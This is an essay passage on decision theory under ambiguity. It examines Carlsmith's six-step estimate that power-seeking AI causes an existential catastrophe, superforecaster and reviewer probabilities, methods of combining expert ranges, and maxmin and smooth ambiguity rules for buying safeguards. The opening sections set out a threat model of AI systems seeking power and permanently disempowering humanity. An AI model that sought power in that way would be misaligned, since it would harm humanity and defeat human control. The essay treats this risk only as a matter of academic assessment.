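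In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides one route to disaster into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. He gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. In 2023, a group of superforecasters considered the same steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 80% |
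| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

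When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the steps, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. As in the surveys described earlier, medians for different questions need not be consistent with each other.

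Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, also asked outsiders to review his argument. Among the twelve whose reviews are public, overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, putting step 3 at 0.1% and step 5 at 0.5%. Nate Soares gave the highest, and wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% was much too low.

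### Multiplying the ranges

Write A₁ to Aₙ for the steps. The probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps, whether or not the steps are independent. If an expert gives a separate range for each factor, the lower probability of the chain is the product of the lower ends, and the upper probability is the product of the upper ends. With six steps of 0.5 to 0.9 each, the result runs from 0.5⁶, about 0.016, to 0.9⁶, about 0.53. A maxmin chooser would pay up to 53 for the safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, although the midpoints of the six ranges multiply to only about 0.12.

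Multiplication isn't safe if the expert has judged each step by itself, without assuming the earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory's air filter fails in 10% of accidents and its alarm also fails in 10%. Both fail together in 1% of accidents if the failures are independent, but in 10% if one power cut always causes both, and in none if they never coincide. In general, if the steps have unconditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, all we know is that

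max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. If the expert gives ranges, the lower limit uses their lower ends and the upper limit uses their upper ends. Six unconditional ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 give a range of 0 to 0.9 for all six steps happening. Even six unconditional probabilities of exactly 0.9 give a range of 0.4 to 0.9. An interviewer who forgets to say "assuming the earlier steps have happened" can lose most of the information in the answers.

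### Ambiguity that nobody reported

So far, all the ranges have come from one expert. Combining several experts step by step can create ambiguity that none of them expressed.

Suppose a catastrophe happens if someone builds a dangerous AI system and then nobody stops it. An engineer gives the first step a probability of 90% and the second, if the first happens, 10%. A diplomat gives them 10% and 90%. Both conclude that the risk is 9%. But multiplying the lowest answers for each step gives 1%, and multiplying the highest gives 81%. A maxmin chooser who uses the experts' totals would pay up to 9 for the safeguard, while one who uses the step-by-step range would pay up to 81.

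A Bayesian can make the same mistake. If she averages the experts' answers at each step, she gets 50% for each, for a total of 25%, though both experts say 9%. If she averages their whole distributions instead, the first step still gets 50%, but the second gets only 18%, because a dangerous system would be evidence that the engineer was right, and the engineer thinks people would probably stop it.

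The reviews of Carlsmith's argument show how much this matters. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every one of the six steps. The highest product from any one reviewer is 44%, while the product of the highest answers at each step is 54%. The gap is modest because the most worried reviewer gave high probabilities at nearly every step. Without the two most worried reviewers, the highest individual product falls to 11%, but the product of the highest answers is still 41%. This gap is wider because the other seven reviewers doubted different steps, and taking the highest answer at each step discards all their doubts.

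Some of those differences may come from how people understood the steps. Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and thinks the overall probability is less ambiguous. Someone who counts many systems as "planning" will give step 1 a high probability and may give step 3 a low one. Combining her probability for step 1 with the step 3 probability of someone who uses a narrower definition gives a number that fits neither definition.

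Still, the two experts' agreement on 9% is not very reassuring, because their reasons are opposite. The engineer presumably knows more about whether someone can build the system, and the diplomat about whether governments would stop it. If we trust each of them in their own field, the estimate is 90% of 90%, or 81%. Combining answers from different experts is reasonable when each step falls within a different expert's field. Otherwise, it is better to keep each expert's answers together.

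### Planning for what you will learn

Another argument for recombining concerns decisions made over time. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, study a decision maker who follows her experts when they agree and uses maxmin when they don't. They show that she may regret her plans if some of the uncertainty resolves along the way.

Suppose a government can wait to see whether anyone builds the dangerous system, and then spend 100 on a defence that halves the risk of losing 1,000. Today, both experts put the expected loss without the defence at 90. The engineer thinks the government would probably have to pay for the defence, at an expected cost of 90, to prevent an expected loss of only 45. Planning to buy therefore has a worst case of −135, compared with −90 for planning not to, so a maxmin chooser plans not to buy.

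Then someone builds the system. The diplomat now puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, which makes the worst case −900 without the defence and −550 with it, so the government buys the defence it had planned to refuse.

Bastianello and colleagues solve this by enlarging the set until it is rectangular. If E₁ to Eₘ are the things the decision maker might learn, a rectangular set contains every distribution of the form

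p = Σ q(Eₖ) pₖ(· | Eₖ),

where q and each pₖ come from the original set. In words, it contains every combination of one expert's probabilities for the news with any expert's judgment of what would follow from it. For the engineer and the diplomat, this includes the pairs that give 1% and 81%. With the larger set, the government plans from the start to buy the defence if someone builds the system, and then does so. Every original expert keeps a veto, and the enlarged group agrees with the original one about the likelihood of the news and about what would follow from it.

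A drawback of the rectangular set is that the government will sometimes overrule experts who agree. It would pay up to 81 for the general safeguard, although both experts value it at 9. The set also depends on what the government expects to learn. If it expected to learn nothing until the catastrophe either happened or didn't, the original set would cause no conflict and the risk would be 9%. The promise of a progress report widens the range to 1–81% without being evidence about the danger, so a rectangular set is hard to defend as a description of the evidence.

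The conflict also arises partly because the government doesn't reassess its experts when it learns that the system has been built. The engineer had put the chance of this at 90% and the diplomat at 10%. Under the likelihood rule described earlier, with τ = 0.15, the government would now drop the diplomat and decline the defence as planned. A Bayesian who began with equal weights on the two experts would now put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, just below the 20% at which the defence is worth buying, and would also decline.

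A rectangular set seems most useful to a government that will make many decisions in stages and can't bind its successors to a plan. For a single decision now, the experts' whole distributions are a better starting point.

### Distributions in place of ranges

Many analysts prefer a Monte Carlo simulation to multiplying the ends of ranges. They give each step a probability distribution, then draw a random value from each distribution and multiply the values, repeating the draw and multiplication thousands of times.

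*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies this method to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. In its simplified example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is practically zero. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilisations 21% of the time.

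Multiplying the ends of the ranges would have given an expected number of civilisations between 0 and about 51,000, so the chance of an empty galaxy could be almost anything. The simulation puts that chance at 21% by also assuming that every value within a range is equally likely and that the factors vary independently. The table shows how such assumptions affect the result for six steps, each ranging from 0.5 to 0.9. For the simulations, the low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

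| Treatment of the six steps | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional ranges, Fréchet bounds | 0% | none | 90% |
| Conditional ranges, ends multiplied | 1.6% | none | 53% |
| All values equally likely, steps vary independently | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| All values equally likely, steps rise and fall together | 2% | 17% | 46% |

When the values for each step are drawn independently, a high value for one step is usually multiplied by a lower value for another, so extreme products are rare. But someone who underestimates one step often underestimates the others for the same reason, such as a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the upper figure more than doubles. Carlsmith also found that sampling narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, and noted that the sampling missed some correlations.

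*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied the method to AI. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities, and to give a probability for each step of an argument based on Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

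The comparison with aliens fails here because a catastrophe is a single event. With aliens, the same unknown factors apply to all 100 billion stars, so the expected number of civilisations can be large even though there is a good chance of none. For a single event, the earlier argument for using the arithmetic mean to choose between policies still applies. In Bates's simulation, that mean stays close to 19% when the draws are independent. The 1.6% is the value of a typical artificial forecast rather than the chance of disaster.

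A maxmin chooser who used the 95th percentile of the same simulation as her upper probability would pay about 50 for the safeguard, because the risk is 50% or more in about 5% of the artificial forecasts. She would pay 19 if she used the average and 1.6 if she used the geometric mean.

Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" to correlation between the steps. Drawing each answer from a different person also recombines experts in the way that turned 9% into 1–81%. Sandberg and colleagues recombined published estimates in the same way. The original estimates of the number of civilisations in our galaxy spanned 11 orders of magnitude, but the recombined ones had a lower tail spanning more than 30. They regard the wider range as a correction because they think the original authors were overconfident. That is plausible, but they also note that much of the disagreement over one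 factor is about which requirements belong to it and which belong to the next. Random recombination can then count a requirement twice or leave it out.

### Scenarios that add up

Some multi-step estimates average over scenarios instead of following a single chain, as in the earlier example that combined the expert panel's 2% risk under slow AI progress with its 10% risk under rapid progress. If q is the chance of rapid progress, the total risk is

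(1 − q) × 2% + q × 10% = 2% + 8% × q.

If q lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the total runs from 2.8% to 6%.

This range is easy to make too wide by accident. A spreadsheet might list the probability of slow progress as 0.5 to 0.9 and that of rapid progress as 0.1 to 0.5. Combining the lower ends and the upper ends separately would give 2% to 6.8%. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.6 for the lower figure and 1.4 for the upper.

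The two risks can also be ranges. Suppose the risk is 0.5–4% under slow progress and 3–20% under rapid progress. The total risk is lowest, at 0.75%, when both risks are at their lower ends and q = 0.1, and highest, at 12%, when both are at their upper ends and q = 0.5.

### Routes that nobody listed

A chain of steps describes one route, and a catastrophe may happen by another. If s is the probability of the listed route and o is the probability of a catastrophe when that route fails, the total is

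s + (1 − s) × o.

Omitting the second term can only lower the result, so the product of the lower ends is still a valid lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe, but the product of the upper ends may not be a valid upper bound. This is particularly bad for a maxmin chooser, whose decision about the safeguard depends on the upper bound.

Carlsmith describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he studies because, for example, AI systems that don't meet his definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but his estimate leaves out people who use AI for terrible ends.

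The omitted routes can be more probable than the whole chain. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five steps and put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. According to *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he put misuse at 8%, about three times as much. The essay also points to a single hostile system among many friendly ones, a gradual loss of human influence, and dangers that nobody has imagined. A decision maker can ask experts for a range for "any other route", though the experts will have little evidence to base it on.

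### Do more steps mean lower answers?

Some critics think multi-step estimates are biased downwards even when the list of routes is complete. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that he then had a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

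Arbital describes several errors in multi-step estimates. People find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the early steps happened, so their "conditional" probabilities stay too close to the unconditional ones. They also avoid extreme answers. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a chain of six steps more than 53%, or a chain of twenty more than 12%. Adding steps can therefore lower the upper end of an interval without any new evidence.

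The same habit raises the estimated risk when the steps are things that must go right. Suppose humanity survives only if six things go well, and an expert gives each a probability range of 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of survival is then 1.6–53%, so the risk of catastrophe is 47–98%. The same ranges gave a risk of 1.6–53% when the steps were six things that must go wrong. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers, including Soares, thought he should have broken survival, rather than disaster, into steps.

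In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defends multiplying the probabilities of each stage. He points out that businesses routinely predict what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each stage, and says this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can count how many visitors pass each stage, which nobody can do for extinction. Kaufman also admits that his first estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work mistakenly included so many categories of "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure.

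Forecasting an outcome without dividing it into steps also introduces bias. Farnam Street, a website about decision making, quotes a passage by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reporting that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough.

Carlsmith checked his answer by using fewer steps. He gave 65% to the first step, 35% to the second and third combined, and 20% to the rest, which again comes to about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to ask one group for the probability of each step and a similar group for the total probability. If the answers differ, a decision maker has a reason to widen her range, but she can't tell from the difference alone which group is closer to the truth.

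### Keeping track of the links

Analysts can use credal networks and probability boxes for calculations that are too large to do by hand. A credal network is a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probabilities of others, and each conditional probability can be a range. A program then searches for the lowest and highest probability of the catastrophe. A probability box describes a quantity, such as the number of deaths, by setting lower and upper limits on the chance that it stays below each possible value, so an analyst doesn't have to choose the shape of the distribution.

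The analyst has to supply the assumptions that these tools work from. A missing arrow in a credal network means that one event gives no further information about another once we know the events that directly affect it. If the analyst enters a separate range for each step, the program will also pair the engineer's 90% with the diplomat's 90% and give 81%. She can prevent this by adding an event, "which expert is right", that has an unknown probability and affects both steps. The program then keeps each expert's answers together and gives 9%.

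## How much does a decision depend on how the set was built?

The constructions described so far give very different sets for the same danger, but the differences matter only if they change a decision. To see how often that happens, suppose the safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 costs 0.5, 2 or 10. By the formula from the first section, it is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.5%, 2% or 10%, respectively.

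### One safeguard, six sets

The table applies the maxmin rule to six sets for AI risk by 2100, ordered by upper probability. "Yes" means that a maxmin chooser buys the safeguard. The last column gives the weight on the worst case, α, above which an alpha-maxmin chooser buys it at the 2% threshold.

| How the set was built | Range | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 10% | α needed at 2% |
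|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters' median alone | 0.38% | no | no | no | never buys |
| Lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely" | 0–1% | yes | no | no | never buys |
| XPT medians, superforecasters and AI experts | 0.38–3% | yes | yes | no | 0.62 |
| LEAP experts' medians, slow and rapid AI progress | 2–10% | yes | yes | tie | 0 |
| Medians of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12–20% | yes | yes | yes | 0.09 |
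| XPT answers, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.0001–37% | yes | yes | yes | 0.05 |

The last row leaves out the seven answers of zero, as Grilo does, a choice that hardly affects the upper end.

The rows don't all describe the same event. The three XPT answers are about extinction, and the IPCC row is based on a hypothetical panel that calls extinction from AI "exceptionally unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also counted a collapse lasting at least a million years, and the institute's LEAP figures are for the death of a tenth of humanity.

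A less severe event has a higher threshold because it would cause a smaller loss. If the death of a tenth of humanity is a tenth as bad as extinction, a safeguard that costs 2 is worth buying only if the probability is above 20%. A maxmin chooser with the LEAP figures would then turn it down, although her row is marked "yes". Someone who also counts the future generations lost through extinction would set the threshold higher still. A government therefore can't justify a safeguard against extinction by using the higher probability of a less severe disaster.

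### The upper end decides

The most a maxmin chooser would pay for the safeguard ranges from 0.38 in the first row to 37 in the last, nearly a hundredfold difference. The lower ends don't contribute to this difference, and replacing them all with zero wouldn't change any "yes" or "no" in the table.

This is awkward because the upper end is usually the least reliable number in the set. A median draws on everybody's answers. One reader points out in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that, for extinction from any cause, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median spans only a factor of two. For the specialists in existential risk, it spans a factor of five. The 95th percentile, by contrast, depends on very few people. For AI, only about eight of the 156 positive answers lie above it. If the participants were a random sample of a larger group, its true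 95th percentile could plausibly be anywhere between the 13th-highest and 3rd-highest answers.

A maxmin chooser's "yes" also has less support in her set than her "no". She refuses the safeguard only if no probability in her set supports buying it, but she buys it even if only the highest does. At the 0.5% threshold, five of the six sets give "yes", but only LEAP's lies entirely above the threshold.

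### A safeguard with a risk of its own

The upper end has this much power only because the safeguard does nothing except lower one risk. Suppose instead that a government is considering a switch that can shut down every AI data centre in an emergency. It costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk from AI, p. But an enemy might seize it and cause an equally bad disaster, which adds a risk s. The expected loss is 1,000p without the switch and about 1 + 900p + 1,000s with it. If the set allows every combination of p and s, a maxmin chooser buys the switch when

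p⁺ > k/(rL) + s⁺/r,

where s⁺ is the highest value of s in the set. Because the switch removes only a tenth of the AI risk, each extra percentage point on s⁺ has to be matched by ten on p⁺.

If p ranges from 0.38% to 3% and s from 0.01% to 0.1%, the threshold is 2% and the government buys the switch. If another expert joins the panel and says that s could be 0.5%, the threshold rises to 6% and the government declines. An additional pessimist can therefore prevent the purchase, whereas with the simple safeguard they could only encourage it.

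The result also depends on whether the set keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose the expert who puts p at 0.38% puts s at 0.5%, and the one who puts p at 3% puts s at 0.01%. With the switch, the expected loss is 9.4 by the first expert's figures and 28.1 by the second's. Without it, the second expert's expected loss is 30. A maxmin chooser who keeps each expert's distribution whole therefore buys the switch, because it lowers the worst expected loss from 30 to 28.1. If she instead combines the highest p with the highest s, the expected loss with the switch is 33, and she declines.

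Real experts may not divide so neatly. In the XPT, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If the people most worried about AI were also the most worried about the switch, the two methods would give similar answers.

If a more powerful switch removed nine tenths of the AI risk, the expected loss with it would be 6.4 for the first expert and 4.1 for the second. The worst case would then come from the first expert, who fears the switch, whereas without the switch it comes from the second, who fears AI. Ilut and Schneider describe this as a general feature of maxmin, in which the pessimistic belief depends on the plan. Someone who would lose from a rise in sea level values insurance as if the rise were likely, while someone who would gain from it acts as if it were very unlikely. The lower end of one probability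 range can therefore matter as much as the upper end of another.

### Trading a wider set for a milder attitude

Suppose a minister wants to act as if the probability of catastrophe were 3%. She can use the two XPT medians, 0.38% and 3%, with α = 1. She can also use the XPT percentiles, roughly 0 to 37%, with α = 0.08, because 8% of 37% is about 3%. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration give the same result with α = 0.145. In general, a set produces the figure p* when

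α = (p* − p⁻)/(p⁺ − p⁻).

For the simple safeguard, these combinations lead to the same decision at every price, so nobody could tell from her purchases which one she was using. This causes trouble when different people choose the set and the attitude. Scientists may widen the set as a precaution, and a minister who doesn't know this may then apply α = 1, so the government counts the same caution twice. Or she may find 37% absurd and lower α until the answer looks reasonable, which discards most of what the scientists told her.

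The combinations do give different answers when the minister stands to gain from a disaster. The earlier ticket pays 100 if the event happens, so a buyer's worst case is the *lowest* probability. With the medians and α = 1, the ticket is worth 0.38 to her. With the percentiles and α = 0.08, it is worth about 34. In the second case she acts on 3% when she buys protection and on 34% when she bets on disaster, which is strange behavior for a cautious official. If a set gives sensible answers only with an α this small, the set is probably too wide.

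### Separating information from attitude

Crès and colleagues mention a common criticism of maxmin that has the same source. When someone uses a single probability, we can't tell whether she has precise information or treats uncertain situations as if the odds were known.

The model of Gajdos and colleagues separates the information a decision maker receives from the set of probabilities she uses to decide. The information is a set P, said to contain the true probabilities, and the set to which she applies maxmin is C. Two of the axioms ensure that C never extends beyond P. One requires her to treat precise odds in the ordinary way, and the other requires her to prefer option f to option g whenever f is at least as good under every probability in P.

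The model also defines person B as "more cautious", or more averse to imprecision, than person A if B prefers a bet with known odds to the same bet with imprecise odds whenever A does. Given one further axiom, about how people treat mixtures, Gajdos and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when B's selected set contains A's for every P. The comparison works even if the two people differ in how much they dislike ordinary risk.

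With more axioms, the selected set takes a specific form:

C = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP.

Here s(P) is the Steiner point of P, a central point that for an interval is the midpoint, and ε measures aversion to imprecision on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision maker shrinks the set towards s(P). If she is given the range 0.38% to 3%, the midpoint is 1.69%. With ε = 0 she uses only the midpoint, with ε = ½ she uses 1.04% to 2.35%, and with ε = 1 she uses the full range.

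For the safeguard, this rule is the same as alpha-maxmin with α = (1 + ε)/2, so α can't fall below one half. Someone given a range of 0 to 37% must therefore act on at least 18.5%, and can't match the choices of a person who acts on 3%. This rules out the strangest cases in which a change in attitude offsets a change in the set, but it makes the choice of P even more important. The median of the positive XPT answers on extinction from AI, converted from the annual rate that Grilo gives, is about 1%. A minister with no aversion to imprecision would still act on a figure more than 18 times as high, because the midpoint ignores how many forecasters hold each view. Survey organisers also can't honestly tell her that the truth lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

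The separation is still useful for measuring attitudes. Giraud and Tallon, in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?*, argue that explicit information is crucial for measuring them. An adviser could ask the minister what she would pay for the safeguard if a trustworthy source told her only that the probability was between 0.38% and 3%. If she says 2.35, her ε is about one half, and the adviser can apply that value to whatever set the scientists later produce. This way, she states her attitude before she knows which policy it will favour.

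But one number may not be enough to describe her attitude. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, object to the usual procedure of consulting experts, merging their answers and then deciding. The French actuaries wanted to treat conflict between experts differently from imprecision within each expert's answer, and a decision maker can't do that once the answers are merged.

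### Giving each prior a weight

The smooth ambiguity model, which appeared earlier in the work on climate sensitivity, makes the decision depend less on the upper bound by giving each prior a weight. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) applies a function φ to each prior's expected utility before taking the weighted average. If φ is linear, the decision maker is an ordinary Bayesian. The more concave φ is, the more the priors with low expected utility affect the decision.

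This calculation uses φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where θ measures aversion to ambiguity, and starts with the two XPT medians at equal weight. It then adds a third prior of 37% with a weight of only 1%, which reduces the weights on the other two to 49.5% each. The table gives the most she would pay for the safeguard.

| Aversion to ambiguity | Priors of 0.38% and 3% | With 37% added at a weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
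| None (θ = 0, Bayesian) | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| θ = 0.005 | 1.77 | 3.58 |
| θ = 0.01 | 1.85 | 9.71 |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | 3 | 37 |

Under maxmin, the added prior multiplies the price by more than twelve, whatever its weight. With θ = 0.005, the prior only doubles the price, and giving it a smaller weight would reduce the effect further. An extreme answer can then count partially instead of being fully in or out of the set, which is an advantage when the top of the range depends on eight people.

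This protection can disappear when the stakes are very high. With an exponential φ, multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as multiplying θ by ten, and at θ = 0.1 the 37% prior already determines almost the whole price. A power function avoids this because its results scale with the stakes, but the decision maker then has to justify choosing one curve over another.

Klibanoff and colleagues consider it a key feature of their model that it separates ambiguity, which is a property of a person's beliefs, from her attitude to ambiguity, which φ describes. *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (Epstein 2010) argues that two thought experiments in the style of Ellsberg's urns undermine both the model's foundations and this separation. Defenders answer that the model handles both cases naturally. Gajdos and colleagues make the more practical point that the priors and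 weights in the smooth model are the person's own, and nothing connects them to the available information unless we assume that the two coincide. A government working from a survey can therefore rely on the separation only as far as it can justify its weights.

### The weights behind the boundary

A Bayesian will say that the decision maker concedes the argument by using the smooth model, because she adopted a set when she couldn't justify weights, and the smooth model requires them. The Bayesian will add that she was using weights from the start. When she draws the line at the 95th percentile, she gives the eight people above it no weight, and under maxmin the estimate of the person on the line alone determines whether she buys the safeguard. On this view, it would be more honest to state the weights and let others criticise them.

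The last column of the first table supports the Bayesian approach, because α can also be read as a weight. A Bayesian who gives weight w to the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration, and the rest to the sceptics, buys the safeguard at the 2% threshold if w is above 9.5%. At the 0.5% threshold, w needs to be only 1.9%, and at 10% it needs to be almost 50%. Maxmin recommends buying the safeguard in all three cases, so its answer does not show that the most expensive purchase requires about 26 times as much confidence in the concerned side as the cheapest.

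A defender of sets can accept most of this and use the set more modestly, as a sensitivity test. The decision maker checks whether the best choice stays the same across the set, as with the range of weight limits b earlier. If it doesn't, she finds the probability or weight at which the choice changes. She may not know whether the concerned side deserves 20% or 40% of the weight but still be sure that it deserves more than 9.5%.

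For cheap measures, the test can give the same result whichever group is right about the risk. At a price of 0.1, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%, so both the sceptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned group, at 20%, would buy it. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold". That is true of any measure with a threshold below 1%, but not of the safeguard that costs 10, which is worth buying at 25% but not at 1%.

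The test still needs a range of probabilities. If the range is from 0 to 1, almost every decision will fail the test, and if it is too narrow, a decision may pass only because nobody included the probability that would have changed it. But the choice of boundary matters less here than under maxmin, because one extreme answer can show that a decision is disputed without settling the dispute. At the price of 10, the two sides of the collaboration disagree and the government still has to choose. It can apply maxmin and buy the safeguard, or ask whether it trusts the concerned side at least as much as the sceptics.

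## What if some risks are much more ambiguous than others?

A government with a limited budget has to choose which risks to reduce, and the evidence on some is much better than on others. Geologists can date old eruptions and astronomers can count asteroids, but there is no record of past AI takeovers. If the government's decision rule responds to ambiguity, this difference in evidence alone can determine which risk it spends money on reducing.

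### What our survival rules out

How long humanity has survived is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to bound this risk. If natural hazards have a constant chance μ of wiping us out each year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, so the rate is probably below that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second bound to one in 870,000.

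The likelihood-ratio rule described earlier gives a similar result. With τ = 0.15, humanity's 200,000 years of survival rule out natural extinction rates above about one in 105,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. Even the most cautious bound, one in 14,000 a year, is only 0.7% a century. A maxmin chooser who accepts that bound would not buy a safeguard against natural extinction this century if its threshold were 1%.

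Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias it. If a species needs a long time to develop science, its scientists will look back on a long history however dangerous that history was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this selection effect in several ways. In the model where science depends on one lucky step that could happen at any time, correcting for the effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so their scientists would see a short record, whereas ours is long.

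The correction is large only if science was very unlikely to arrive much sooner than it did. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, our survival for that long is no evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other mammals, whose extinctions had little effect on whether humans would develop science.

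These bounds apply only to extinction, since humanity could survive any number of disasters that each killed a tenth of all people. They also assume the hazards have not grown, but modern travel, for instance, may have made natural diseases more dangerous. Even so, anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease above one in 1,000 a year has to believe modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14-fold.

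For dangers that people create, we have to rely mainly on judgment. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of John F. Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the risk from natural causes. If only one in 100,000 would, the risk was far below that bound. Both the odds of war and the chance that it would end humanity are guesses, and we have no long record to check them against. Engineered pandemics and AI pose the same problem, and for AI the survey estimates span many orders of magnitude.

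### Two ways to judge the same spending

Suppose risk A is exactly 1% and risk B lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. The two disasters are equally bad, they can't both happen, and the same amount of money can halve either risk.

| | Total risk that remains | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halve A | 0.6% to 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| Halve B | 1.05% to 3.5% | 0.05 to 2.5 points |

A maxmin chooser who looks at the total risk halves B, because the worst case is then 3.5%, compared with 5.5% if she halves A. One who looks at the difference her money makes halves A, because that is sure to remove 0.5 percentage points, while halving B might remove only 0.05.

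With separate intervals like these, the outcome standard compares the upper ends of the two ranges and the difference standard compares the lower ends. The lower end was irrelevant under maxmin for the single safeguard in the previous section, but here the lower ends determine the choice of someone who cares about the difference she makes. If only B's lower end changed, from 0.1% to 1.1%, she would switch to B.

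The two standards agree when attitudes to ambiguity are less extreme. Under alpha-maxmin, the outcome standard favours halving B if α is above about 0.18, and the difference standard favours it if α is below about 0.82. Both favour halving B between those values, so most of the conflict comes from giving nearly all the weight to the worst case.

The difference standard also requires a definition of making a difference. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, Rethink Priorities asks whether work on existential risk must avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or whether lowering the probability is enough. The table assumes that lowering it is enough. On the stricter definition, halving A makes no difference in 99.5% of cases, so it no longer looks like the safe choice.

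### Caring about the world or about one's own contribution

The difference standard is natural for a donor choosing between malaria nets, which researchers have tested, and AI safety research, which may achieve nothing. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reply that an altruist who dislikes ambiguity should dislike ambiguity about the state of the world rather than about her own effect on it.

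They illustrate this with Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose you already hold a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn with unknown proportions is red. You can add a ticket on black, either from the same urn or from the urn with 50 balls of each colour. Adding the ticket from the known urn has a less ambiguous effect. But adding the ticket from the unknown urn guarantees you $100 in total, so it removes all ambiguity about what you end up with.

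Reducing an ambiguous risk can work the same way. In the table, the range of total risk is 4.9 points wide after halving A and half as wide after halving B. Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that spending on pandemic preparedness, for example, makes humanity's prospects more ambiguous. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, but their point about humanity's prospects matters most to people who disagree.

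*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument about what happens when several people follow the difference standard. Its example uses bets on urns, but it carries over to risks. Suppose two experts agree that risks C and D add up to 5%, but one says that C is 4% and D is 1%, and the other says the reverse. One donor can halve C and another can halve D, or each can instead remove 0.6 percentage points from a third, well-understood risk.

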